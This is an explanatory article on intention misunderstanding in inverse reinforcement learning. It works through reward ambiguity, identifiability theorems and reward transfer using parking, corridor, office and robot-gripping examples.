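# Intention misunderstanding in inverse reinforcement learning

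## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and why it is expected to generalise

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal, represented as a numerical reward, from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. With IRL, an engineer who cannot say in numbers what makes a good helicopter manoeuvre can supply recordings of an expert pilot instead.

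Stuart Russell introduced the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Ng and Russell (2000) published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward function with which it can act well in some domain (quoted in Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). By then, economists had been estimating preferences from sequences of choices for more than a decade, under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields arrived at nearly the same mathematics. In robotics, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents IRL and copying the demonstrated actions directly as the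 two main ways of learning from demonstrations.

### A goal written as a reward function

IRL needs a formal description of an agent in its surroundings, usually a Markov decision process. The example here is a driver looking for a parking space.

The *state*, s, is everything about the present that affects what can happen next, such as where the car is, which way it points and which bays are free. An *action*, a, is something the driver can do, such as turning the wheel or braking. The *dynamics*, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability that the car ends up in state s′ when the driver takes action a in state s. Ice on the tarmac changes the dynamics but not what the driver wants. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car reached that state.

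A *reward function*, R(s, a, s′), attaches a number to each such transition. It might give 10 when the car comes to rest in a free bay, −50 when it scrapes a neighbour and 0 otherwise. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a whole drive is worth

G = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy is optimal if it takes only actions that lead to the highest expected total reward.

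Suppose the driver is at the entrance of a car park. A left turn leads to a single bay, which the car reaches on its second move. A right turn leads to a row of eight bays, any of which it can reach on its fourth. Any bay is worth 10 on arrival, and γ is 0.9. The first move carries no discount, so turning left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning right is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, and an optimal driver turns left. These totals are the optimal *Q-values*, Q⋆(s, a), which give the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

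### The inverse problem and its three usual behaviour models

IRL treats the reward function in this description as unknown and tries to infer it. The learner has the states and actions, usually the dynamics and the discount factor, and a set of observations D = (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), … of the *demonstrator*, the person or machine whose behaviour it studies. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward function that best explains those observations.

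Parking suits this set-up unusually well. Steinhardt and Evans, machine-learning researchers who have written about the pitfalls of IRL, point out that a car can log the driver's controls while a simulator supplies the dynamics. A video or a history book contains neither, so somebody has to decide what counts as an action before goals can be inferred.

The Bayesian form of the problem makes the logic explicit:

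P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Πᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R).

The left-hand side is the probability of a reward function given the data. It is proportional to the *prior*, P(R), times the *likelihood*. The prior is how plausible the reward function was beforehand, and the likelihood is the probability that a demonstrator with that reward function would have taken the recorded actions. Computing the likelihood requires an assumption about how a goal produces actions, called the *behaviour model*. Most current algorithms use one of three behaviour models, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

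The simplest is **optimality**, which Ng and Russell assumed. The demonstrator takes an action only if no other has a higher Q-value:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q⋆(s, a) = max over a′ of Q⋆(s, a′).

This rule is harsh for real data, because a single right turn at the entrance would rule out the reward function above even if the driver had turned left on a hundred earlier days.

**Boltzmann rationality** allows for mistakes. Every action has some chance, and better ones have more:

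π(a | s) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q⋆(s, a′)).

The parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the probability of picking the better action approaches 1. With β = 1 the driver at the entrance turns left about 85 per cent of the time. Ramachandran and Amir built the first Bayesian IRL algorithm on this model in 2007.

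The **maximum causal entropy** model changes what the demonstrator is trying to maximise. Entropy, H, measures how spread out a choice is over the available actions, and the demonstrator here maximises reward plus a bonus for it:

E [ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + α H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ].

The weight α sets the size of the bonus. The resulting policy again has the exponential form,

π(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) / α) / Σ_a′ exp(Q_soft(s, a′) / α),

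but with "soft" Q-values, which count the entropy bonuses still to come:

Q_soft(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ α log Σ_a′ exp(Q_soft(s′, a′) / α) ].

The maximum-entropy model makes different predictions from Boltzmann rationality, as the car park example shows. The right turn leads to a choice among eight equally good bays. With α = 1, that choice adds log 8, about 2.08, to the value of arriving there, which raises the value of the right turn from 7.29 to about 8.81, while the left turn stays at 9. The maximum-entropy driver therefore goes left about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the Boltzmann driver with the same reward.

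Skalse and Abate use limited rationality to explain why people might value entropy. People may avoid plans that a single slip would ruin, as when a traveller prefers a direct train to a slightly faster journey with tight connections. Rawat and Rust doubt that people value entropy for its own sake and prefer the economists' interpretation, in which the demonstrator always chooses optimally but responds to things the observer cannot see. Under a particular assumption about how those hidden influences vary, this interpretation gives the same formula. The choice of interpretation matters little for fitting the data, but it matters more for deciding whether an odd choice was a slip or a preference.

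Given a behaviour model, Bayes' rule can update the probability of each candidate reward after an observed action. This example uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and two candidates. The first is the reward above, which gives 10 for any bay. The second is for a driver who wants room to open the doors, and gives 10 for a bay in the row but only 5 for the single bay. Under the second reward, turning left is worth 4.5 and has a probability of about 6 per cent. If the two candidates start out equally probable, one left turn raises the probability of the first to 94 per cent, and two raise it above 99 per cent. The probabilities change only because the left turn is more likely under one reward than the other. If two reward functions give every recorded action the same probability, their relative odds stay at the prior odds, however many actions are recorded.

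### Why infer a goal when one could copy the actions?

*Behavioural cloning* is simpler than inverse reinforcement learning because it only copies the demonstrator. It uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a policy to pairs of states and actions from the demonstrations. This doesn't require a reward function or an explanation of why the demonstrator acted, and it works for many tasks.

The best-known weakness of behavioural cloning is *covariate shift*, a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the clone later visits. For example, a cloned driver that steers slightly wrong can end up in a position the demonstrator was never in. It has no good example to follow there, so it steers worse. One remedy, the DAgger algorithm, lets the clone drive, asks the expert what it should have done in the states it reached, and trains it again on the enlarged data. This requires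 the expert to stay available.

Gammelli and colleagues say that IRL "captures the expert's intent rather than their exact actions", and they illustrate the expected benefit with a drive across a city. A policy trained by behavioural cloning can learn to turn right at a certain junction, but it may not choose a useful action at a junction the expert never visited. A learner that infers the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets absent from the demonstrations.

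Russell's original argument was about changes in the world as well as gaps in the data. As Arora and Doshi summarise it, a reward function transfers better than a policy because even a slight change in the dynamics can make the policy useless, with no straightforward way to repair it. The reward function still applies after the change, so the agent can use it to plan again. If the car park ices over, braking two metres before the wall no longer works, but the agent can plan a new way to stop in the bay without touching anything.

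Economists use the same reasoning to predict the effects of untried policies. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so it is hard to tell from past data how buyers would respond to a lower rate. Gillingham and colleagues, in work that Rawat and Rust describe, estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how people with those preferences would behave under different taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Records of past purchases alone could not have supported this conclusion, which depends on the estimated preferences being correct.

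IRL has also worked in practice. Barnes and colleagues inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Ziebart and colleagues had earlier applied maximum-entropy IRL to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes they had held back for testing. Those routes ran through the same city as the training data, so the taxi result is good evidence that the inferred reward predicts familiar behaviour but rather weak evidence that it is the drivers' real reward.

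Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their method performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from the kerb, and finds a policy that accumulates about the same discounted amount of each feature as the expert does. Such a policy scores about the same as the expert under any weights that aren't too large, including the true ones.

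This much accuracy is enough for someone who wants a robot to repeat a task where it was taught. Skalse and Abate distinguish that purpose from learning what a person wants. For the second purpose, the inferred reward has to be faithful to the demonstrator's intentions, because people will use it in places where matching the old behaviour no longer guarantees that the reward is right.

### Four steps to a misunderstood intention

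*Intention misunderstanding* is what happens when the inferred goal fits the observed behaviour but differs from the demonstrator's real goal in a way that matters in new situations. It unfolds in four steps:

1. The learner observes behaviour. Every morning a driver parks in the bay next to the office door, which also happens to be the only bay in the shade.
2. The learner infers a goal. It settles on a short walk to the door.
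3. The learner computes a plan or a prediction from that goal. At this office, the plan sends the car to the bay by the door, exactly where the driver would have put it.
4. A new situation exposes the difference. At another office the shade is at the far end of the car park. The car stops by the door, in full sun, and the driver had wanted shade all along.

The mistake happens at step 2, but nothing looks wrong until step 4. Observing more mornings at the first office would not help, since the driver would choose the same bay for either reason. A better planner would not help either, because it would only carry out the wrong goal more efficiently. Steinhardt and Evans make the general point that a learner can easily go wrong about an agent's values when it only has to predict actions correctly within the data it already has.

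A learner can recover a reward function that differs from the driver's without misunderstanding the driver's goal. For example, doubling every number in the driver's reward function leaves the best plan the same in every car park, so a learner that recovered the doubled version could plan just as well. In the shade example, the difference is a misunderstanding because the two goals lead to different bays once the layout changes.

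"Intention misunderstanding" is a descriptive label, and the technical literature mostly uses narrower terms. Gammelli and colleagues write of *reward ambiguity* when several reward functions lead to the same optimal policy. Skalse and Abate call the reward function *partially identifiable* when the behaviour narrows it down only to a set, and economists discuss the same difficulty as the identification problem. *Misspecification* means that the behaviour model is wrong, so the learner misreads the actions, for instance by mistaking a habit for a preference. Both kinds of error become apparent in *reward transfer*, the use of a reward function in an environment other than the one where the learner inferred it. The related term *goal misgeneralisation* describes a trained agent that stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for.

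## Why the same behaviour fits many goals

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. In every demonstration, a person walks to a cup in cell 5. A learner watching these walks has two candidates for the person's goal. Goal A is to reach the cup. Goal B is to reach the right-hand end of the corridor, with or without a cup.

Both reward functions give a reward of 1.17 for every step that ends in the goal cell and 0 for any other step. (Using 1.17 makes the later numbers round.) For A, the goal cell is wherever the cup is, and for B it is always cell 5. The discount factor γ is 0.9. A step into an end wall leaves the person in place.

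A person in cell 3 who steps right can reach cell 5 on the second move and stay there, which is worth 1.17 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10.53. Stepping left first delays the arrival by two moves and lowers the total to 8.53. The two Q-values differ by 2, so a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 steps right with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. In cell 4 the same calculation gives 0.90, so the walk from cell 3 to cell 5 has a probability of 0.79. These figures are the same for A and B, because both goals give the same reward for every step as long as the cup is in cell 5.

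Suppose the learner starts with a prior of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B, perhaps because a position is simpler to describe than an object that can move. After n such walks, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | D) = 0.3 × 0.79ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.79ⁿ + 0.7 × 0.79ⁿ) = 0.3.

The common factor cancels for any n, and the same happens with walks that include slips and detours.

Now somebody moves the cup to cell 1. The person, who wanted the cup all along, starts in cell 3. The probability of a left step is 0.88 under goal A and 0.12 under goal B. A learner that uses only B, the more probable goal, predicts a right step with probability 0.88, but the person steps left. A learner that weighted both goals by their probabilities would have given a left step a probability of 0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.35. It would still have predicted a right step, but with probability 0.65 instead of 0.88. One recorded walk with the cup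 on the left would have helped to distinguish the goals, but the demonstrations included none.

### A reward of zero explains everything

The corridor learner had a shortlist of two. Without a shortlist, there are infinitely many candidate reward functions, including one that fits any behaviour. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal under a reward function that is zero everywhere. No action is then better than any other, so walking to the cup and pacing up and down all day are both optimal.

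Ng and Russell worked out the full set of solutions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, for an optimal demonstrator. When the reward depends only on the state, the observed policy π is optimal exactly if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Here R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P_π is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, P_a is the same table for always taking action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R is the list of state values under the observed policy. The condition therefore requires the observed action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would reach.

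The reward R = 0 passes this test. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of two solutions. In the corridor, where the observed policy is to step right, any list of five rewards that never decreases from left to right is a solution. For example, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) describes someone who wants to be in cell 5, while (−5, 0, 0, 0, 0) describes someone who only wants to stay out of cell 1.

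Ng and Russell called this degeneracy a key issue and suggested, as a rule of thumb, preferring the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms its alternatives by the widest margin. This rule eliminates the zero reward, under which all policies tie, but it can't distinguish A from B, because they give the same reward for every step in the demonstrated layout and so produce the same margins.

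*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that no single experiment can show that an agent's reward is not constant. An agent with a constant reward has no reason to prefer one outcome over another, so it may happen to behave just as an agent with a real goal would. The paper's standard for a successful algorithm therefore allows it to return any answer when the true reward is constant.

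The all-zero reward remains the stock example of why IRL is ill-posed, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses it. The example overstates the problem, because a zero reward explains every behaviour only if the demonstrator is assumed to be perfectly optimal and may break ties in any way. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that the example gives a wrong impression, since a constant reward no longer explains every behaviour once the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model. The Boltzmann model also rules out the zero reward, under which the person in cell 3 would step left as often as right, not right 88 times in 100. A and B still fit the behaviour under all three standard behaviour models.

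### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour as it was

A more useful way to describe the ambiguity is to list the changes to a reward function that leave the demonstrator's behaviour the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) lists such changes, and Skalse and Abate later extended the list. Below, R is the original reward function and R′ the altered one.

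*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number:

R′(s, a, s′) = c × R(s, a, s′), with c > 0.

Doubling every reward only changes the units, so it doesn't affect how an optimal demonstrator behaves, but it does affect a noisy one. In the corridor, it doubles the gap in cell 3 from 2 to 4 and raises the probability of a right step from 0.88 to 0.98. Doubling β has the same effect, so a learner that isn't given β can't distinguish a person who wants the cup badly from one who wants it mildly and rarely slips.

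*Potential shaping* starts from an arbitrary number Φ(s) for each state, the state's potential, and adds a discounted difference of potentials to each transition:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel in pairs along any route. The step into a state adds γ times that state's potential Φ. The step out subtracts Φ one move later, when it is discounted by the same factor γ, so the two cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, which changes the route's total from G to G − Φ(s₀). Every route from the same start changes by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

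The individual rewards can still look very different. Suppose each corridor cell's potential is its number. A step from cell 3 to cell 4 then adds 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 to the reward, a step back from 4 to 3 subtracts 1.3, and each moment spent in cell 5 subtracts 0.5. These discounted extras add up to −3 for every endless route from cell 3, direct or roundabout, but somebody reading the reward function would conclude that the person enjoys walking right and dislikes standing at the end. Adding a constant c to all rewards is the special case where every state has potential c / (γ − 1).

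*Redistribution over successor states* (Skalse and colleagues write S′-redistribution) changes how the reward for an action depends on its outcome, but keeps the average:

Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) R′(s, a, s′) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′).

Suppose the corridor floor is wet, and a step succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the person in place. A reward of 10 for a successful step and 0 for a failed one has the same average as a reward of 5 for either outcome, so an observer can't tell from behaviour on this floor whether the person values getting somewhere or just trying. If an outcome has probability zero, its reward doesn't affect the average, so R′ can assign it any number.

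Optimal behaviour leaves still more open. An *optimality-preserving transformation* allows any R′ for which some list of state values ψ satisfies

Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R′(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) ] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under R. One may invent new values for all the states and then set the rewards freely, provided that the old best actions just reach those values and all other actions fall short. Scaling, shaping and redistribution are all special cases.

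Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions give the same Boltzmann-rational policy if and only if shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other, and that the same holds for the maximum causal entropy policy. For a demonstrator who takes every optimal action some of the time, the corresponding transformations are the optimality-preserving ones. Noisy behaviour is thus more informative about the reward than perfect behaviour. An optimal walker steps right whether the advantage of doing so is 0.01 or 100, but a Boltzmann-rational walker slips less often as the advantage grows, so the frequency of slips reveals the size of the advantage. This only works if the person slips in the way the model assumes.

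These results assume that the learner knows the policy in every state, but a record of walks covers only the states that the demonstrator can reach. For that case, Skalse and colleagues add one more freedom to the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy results: the rewards of unreachable transitions can be anything. In the corridor example, if nobody ever moves the cup, no reachable state has the cup in cell 1, and A and B differ only in such unreachable states.

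In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) count how much of the reward a policy leaves undetermined. With the cup fixed, the corridor has five states and two actions, so a reward for each state and action consists of ten numbers. The policy supplies only one independent probability per state, because the probabilities of left and right add up to 1, so five numbers remain undetermined. In general, n states and k actions give nk unknowns and n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

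Those n free numbers turn out to be the values of the states. For a demonstrator with entropy weight α, Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of values v(s) comes with exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy:

R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The simplest choice is v = 0 with α = 1, which makes the reward of each action the logarithm of its probability. In cell 3 that is −0.13 for a right step and −2.13 for a left step. This demonstrator cares about neither the cup nor the end of the corridor and merely dislikes stepping left, yet this reward fits the observed choices perfectly. We can't tell from behaviour how much of an action's appeal comes from the action itself and how much from its consequences. Cao and colleagues point out that a common form of maximum-entropy IRL fixes this split by default, because its formula amounts to assuming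 a short-sighted demonstrator.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

An infinite set of possible rewards isn't necessarily a problem. A robot will fetch the cup from cell 5 equally well with reward A, reward B or a shaped version of either. Skalse and colleagues built a framework for deciding when the remaining ambiguity matters.

We can treat a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns what the learner observes, such as a Boltzmann-rational policy. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). The division of all reward functions into these groups is called the *invariance partition* of f. With unlimited data, the learner can identify the group that contains the true reward function, but the data cannot distinguish between the group's members.

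They describe the purpose of the learned reward in the same way. A use is a function g, which takes a reward function and returns, for example, the best policy in some environment. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The condition requires every reward function in a group to give the same result for that use. Planning a walk with the cup in cell 5 meets the condition for A and B, because both send the robot right, but planning a walk with the cup in cell 1 fails it, because A sends the robot left and B sends it right. Whether an inferred reward is good enough therefore depends on what it will be used for.

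Processing the observations cannot recover information they lack. If two rewards produce the same observations, any summary the learner computes from those observations will also be the same for both. For instance, redistribution does not change a Q-function, so it does not change anything computed from the Q-function, including all three standard models of behaviour.

For use in the environment where the learner watched the demonstrator, the results of Skalse and Abate are mostly reassuring:

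| Behaviour model | What behaviour leaves open | Best policies recovered? | Ranking of all policies recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum causal entropy | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal, takes every optimal action | Any optimality-preserving transformation | Yes | No, apart from special cases |
| Optimal, may ignore some optimal actions | More than that, and possibly the zero reward | No | No |

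The last column matters because planners often fail to find the best policy. Two reward functions can agree on the best route but disagree completely about the second best, so a planner that falls slightly short can do well under one and badly under the other. The table also applies only when the demonstrator follows the stated model, with the same dynamics and discount factor that the learner uses.

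### Why the same ambiguity does harm elsewhere

Some differences between reward functions don't affect behaviour in any task. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) call these differences merely representational and separate them from those that affect behaviour in new tasks. In their set-up, a person has the same private reward in every task, which is added to the task's own reward. For example, a driver gains something by completing a parallel park and also cares about not boxing in the neighbouring cars. When rewards depend only on the state, two private rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task if and only if they differ by a constant. Even scaling the private reward can change behaviour, because a driver who cares twice as much about the neighbours will give up twice as much convenience for them.

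Without an added task reward, more changes to the reward are harmless. Skalse and Abate show that positive scaling and potential shaping are exactly the changes that preserve all preferences between gambles over routes from a given start. Changing the dynamics affects only which gambles are available, not the preferences between them. Shaping preserves these preferences only if the discount factor stays the same.

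Redistribution has no such protection, because its formula contains the dynamics T. Rewards with equal averages under the old probabilities can have different averages under new ones. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a square grid whose edges wrap around, so that an agent leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. In the training environment the floor is slippery, so an agent that chooses "right" moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other three directions work the same way. In the new environment the floor is dry, and the agent always moves in the direction it chooses.

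Two different reward functions for this grid can fit the same behaviour. R₁ gives 1 for any move that ends further right, straight or diagonal, −1 for any move that ends further left, and 0 for a move straight up or down. R₂ gives −1 for a move straight right, 2 for each diagonal move to the right, the opposite values for the corresponding moves to the left, and 0 for a move straight up or down. On the slippery floor, choosing "right" gives an average reward of (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1 under R₂, the same as under R₁. "Left" averages −1 under both, and "up" and "down" average 0. Behaviour on the slippery floor therefore cannot distinguish the two functions, however much of it is observed. On the dry floor the diagonal moves never happen, so an agent maximising R₁ goes right, while one maximising R₂ goes left.

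Skalse and Abate prove that even a small change in the dynamics can do severe damage in the worst case. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale. At 0, the two rank all policies identically in the given environment, and at 1 they rank them in exactly the opposite order. If the new dynamics differ from the old ones at all, even in a single state, then every group of rewards that behaviour can't separate contains pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to it. The theorem covers every behaviour model whose predictions don't change under redistribution, including the three standard ones.

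Suppose a step on the wet corridor floor succeeds with probability 0.9 during the demonstrations and 0.8 afterwards. Behaviour fixes only the step's average reward under the old odds, say at 1. A reward of 3 for a successful step and −17 for a slip has that average, since 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 17 = 1. Under the new odds the average is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 17 = −1, so a step that was worth taking is now one to avoid. Whenever the two sets of probabilities differ, one can choose rewards for the outcomes that give any average under the old set and any other average under the new one. The closer the two sets are, the larger the rewards have to be, but the behaviour puts no limit on their size. Skalse and colleagues had already proved a version of this in 2023, showing that wherever the dynamics differ, the expected reward of an action in the new environment can be anything.

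Shaping causes the same trouble when the discount factor changes. In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent can go from a start s₀ straight to s₂, or visit s₁ on the way. Suppose the direct move has a reward of 5, the move from s₀ to s₁ has a reward of 0, and the move from s₁ to s₂ has a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9 the detour is worth 9, so the agent takes it. Shaping can change the detour's two rewards to −36 and 50 without changing behaviour, because the detour is still worth −36 + 0.9 × 50 = 9. If somebody then uses the two reward functions with γ = 0.8, the detour is worth 8 under the original, still better than 5, but only −36 + 0.8 × 50 = 4 under the shaped version, so the agent goes straight to s₂. With a larger penalty and a larger reward, even a change from 0.9 to 0.89 can reverse the choice. Skalse and Abate prove the same worst-case result for the discount factor as for the dynamics,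 in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

These theorems show that each group contains bad reward functions, but not that a learner will pick one. A learner with any preference for small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose 3 for a step and −17 for a slip, and Skalse and Abate note that a guarantee may be recoverable if the true reward is probably simple and the learner favours simple ones. The result about dynamics also relies on rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, redistribution can't change it, although shaping then makes the reward depend on the old dynamics.

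The corridor is harder to dismiss than these constructions, because A and B are both simple, and each gives a modest reward in a single cell. When the states reachable in the new environment are very different from the old ones, Skalse and colleagues expect the learned reward to depend mostly on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to prefer one answer that fits over another. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) conclude in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* that, without further information, somebody has to supply a rule for choosing which policy to use in the new setting. In the corridor, the rule was to choose the more likely goal, which was B only because the prior gave it a probability of 0.7 before the first demonstration.

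## When one way of doing a task is taken for the task itself

Most tasks can be done in several sensible ways, whereas there was only one sensible way to reach the cup in the corridor. Suppose an office worker carries coffee from the machine to her desk. She can take three equally short routes, past the printer, the windows or the meeting room. She usually walks past the printer out of habit.

Anyone inferring the worker's goal faces two ambiguities. Her actions can fit many goals, as the walk to cell 5 fitted both the cup and the end of the corridor. There are also many ways to pursue the same goal, and she shows only some of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) describe both ambiguities in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noting that a policy can be optimal for many reward functions and that many policies can lead to the same feature counts. Feature counts are the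 totals of whatever the reward depends on, such as metres walked, so policies with the same counts earn the same reward.

When a task has many good solutions, demonstrators leave most of them out, which can mislead a learner about the aim. If every recorded trip passes the printer, a learner may conclude that passing it is part of the aim. The order of a demonstrator's actions, or a side effect of them, can mislead in the same way. Such lopsided data are common in robotics. *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes demonstration sets that may over-represent a few dominant solutions and under-represent rare but useful ones.

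### What maximum entropy does with equally good routes

Ziebart and colleagues wanted a model of behaviour with no preference between routes beyond what their features justify. When every action has a certain outcome, their model gives a whole path ζ the probability

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ).

Here f_ζ lists the feature counts along the path, θ lists the reward for one unit of each feature, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with the same reward have the same probability. If only distance matters, each of the three office routes has probability one third.

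The Boltzmann-rational model doesn't guarantee that equally good routes are equally probable, because it assigns probabilities to single actions rather than to whole routes. If the windows route and the meeting-room route share their first few metres, the worker first chooses between two directions of equal value. The model then gives the printer route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. Ziebart and colleagues use a similar layout to argue for their own model.

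To learn the rewards, the algorithm adjusts θ until the model's average feature counts equal those in the demonstrations. Suppose the worker passes the printer on 8 trips out of 10, and the engineer has included "passes the printer" among the features. With a reward of θ for passing it, the model needs

exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 2) = 0.8,

so exp(θ) = 8 and θ = 2.08. The learner has turned a habit into a goal. If somebody then moves the printer to a far corner, so that passing it lengthens the trip at a cost of 1, the best plan under the inferred reward takes the detour for a net gain of 1.08. The worker herself would walk straight to her desk. Had she passed the printer on all ten trips, no finite reward would have been large enough to match the data.

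Without the printer feature, the model assigns each of the three routes a probability of one third, however often she passes the printer. This prevents it from treating her habit as a goal, but also from detecting a real wish to collect her printouts. Maximum entropy makes routes of equal reward equally likely, but the engineer's list of features determines what the reward can depend on.

For the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, that list consisted of 22 counts covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. The model's score of nearly 80 per cent was the average share of a route's distance that it predicted correctly. Its predictions matched at least nine tenths of the route's length on only 53 per cent of the test trips. On the other trips, some drivers may have chosen equally good alternatives and some may have wanted something that the 22 counts left out, but the matching scores can't distinguish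 between these explanations.

### Counting the intentions that remain

In *On Ambiguity in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Bensch and Hellström proposed an early formal measure of how ambiguous a demonstration is. In their example, a teacher steers a robot by remote control to a green ball and makes it grip the ball. The room contains balls and cubes in red, green and blue, which makes six types of object. An intention is any non-empty set of types that the robot should grip, so there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible intentions. The demonstration rules out every intention that excludes green balls, which leaves 32, including "grip a green ball", "grip any ball", "grip any green object" and "grip anything". Bensch and Hellström define ambiguity as the number of remaining intentions, which they call the size of the hypothesis space.

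Adding a third property with four possible values raises the number of possible intentions from 63 to 16,777,215, and each new kind of object the teacher grips rules out only about half of those that remain. Bensch and Hellström therefore restrict which intentions the robot may consider. If each property must either have one particular value or not matter, the 63 intentions shrink to 12, and only the four named above are left after the teacher grips the green ball.

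If the teacher next grips a red ball, the intention could still be to grip any ball or to grip any object. Gripping more balls won't rule out "any object", because a demonstration can only eliminate intentions that are too narrow to include it. To rule that out, the robot needs other information, and Bensch and Hellström planned to let people comment on its attempts.

A low ambiguity count doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the robot can consider only exact copies of what it saw, a single demonstration reduces the ambiguity to 1. The robot then grips only green balls, even if the teacher wanted balls of any colour.

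Suppose instead that the teacher, out of habit, grips ten green balls in a row. The count stays at four, because the method doesn't take into account how often something happens. But a maximum-entropy learner with colour among its features would conclude that green matters, since someone equally happy with all three colours would pick ten green balls by chance only once in about 59,000 tries. That conclusion would be sound if the teacher picked at random among acceptable balls, but it is wrong here because she is following a habit. Bensch and Hellström suggest decision trees as a way for the robot to learn from repetition too, which would expose it to the same mistake.

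### Subgoals that people achieve without meaning to

When there is only one demonstration, the details of the movement can still help a robot infer what the person intended. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) uses as its main example a person who moves a cracker box into the storage area of a kitchen and then moves a bowl onto the stove. She may have wanted the box in storage, or she may have moved it only because it was in the bowl's way. The list of actions and the final state are the same in both cases. A robot that wrongly infers she wanted the box in storage will put cracker boxes there whenever it cooks, even when they are not in the way.

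The method compares these two explanations by asking which goal the movement served more efficiently. If the box travels from s to q along a trajectory ξ, then for a goal g

P(ξ | g) ∝ exp(−C(ξ) − C*(q, g)) / exp(−C*(s, g)).

C(ξ) is the cost of the observed movement. C*(q, g) is the lowest cost of completing the goal g from where the box ended up, and C*(s, g) is the lowest cost from where it started. The more the person wasted compared with the best way of achieving g, the less probable the movement is under g.

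Suppose the observed movement costs 4 and leaves the box both in storage and out of the bowl's way. Moving the box to the nearest point in storage would have cost only 2, while moving it to the nearest spot clear of the bowl's path would have cost 4. Because the person went further than storage required, she was more likely clearing a path, with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 under equal priors. If we swap the two minimum costs, the storage explanation gets 0.88 instead. After judging each movement, the system drops any subgoal that only prepared for a later one.

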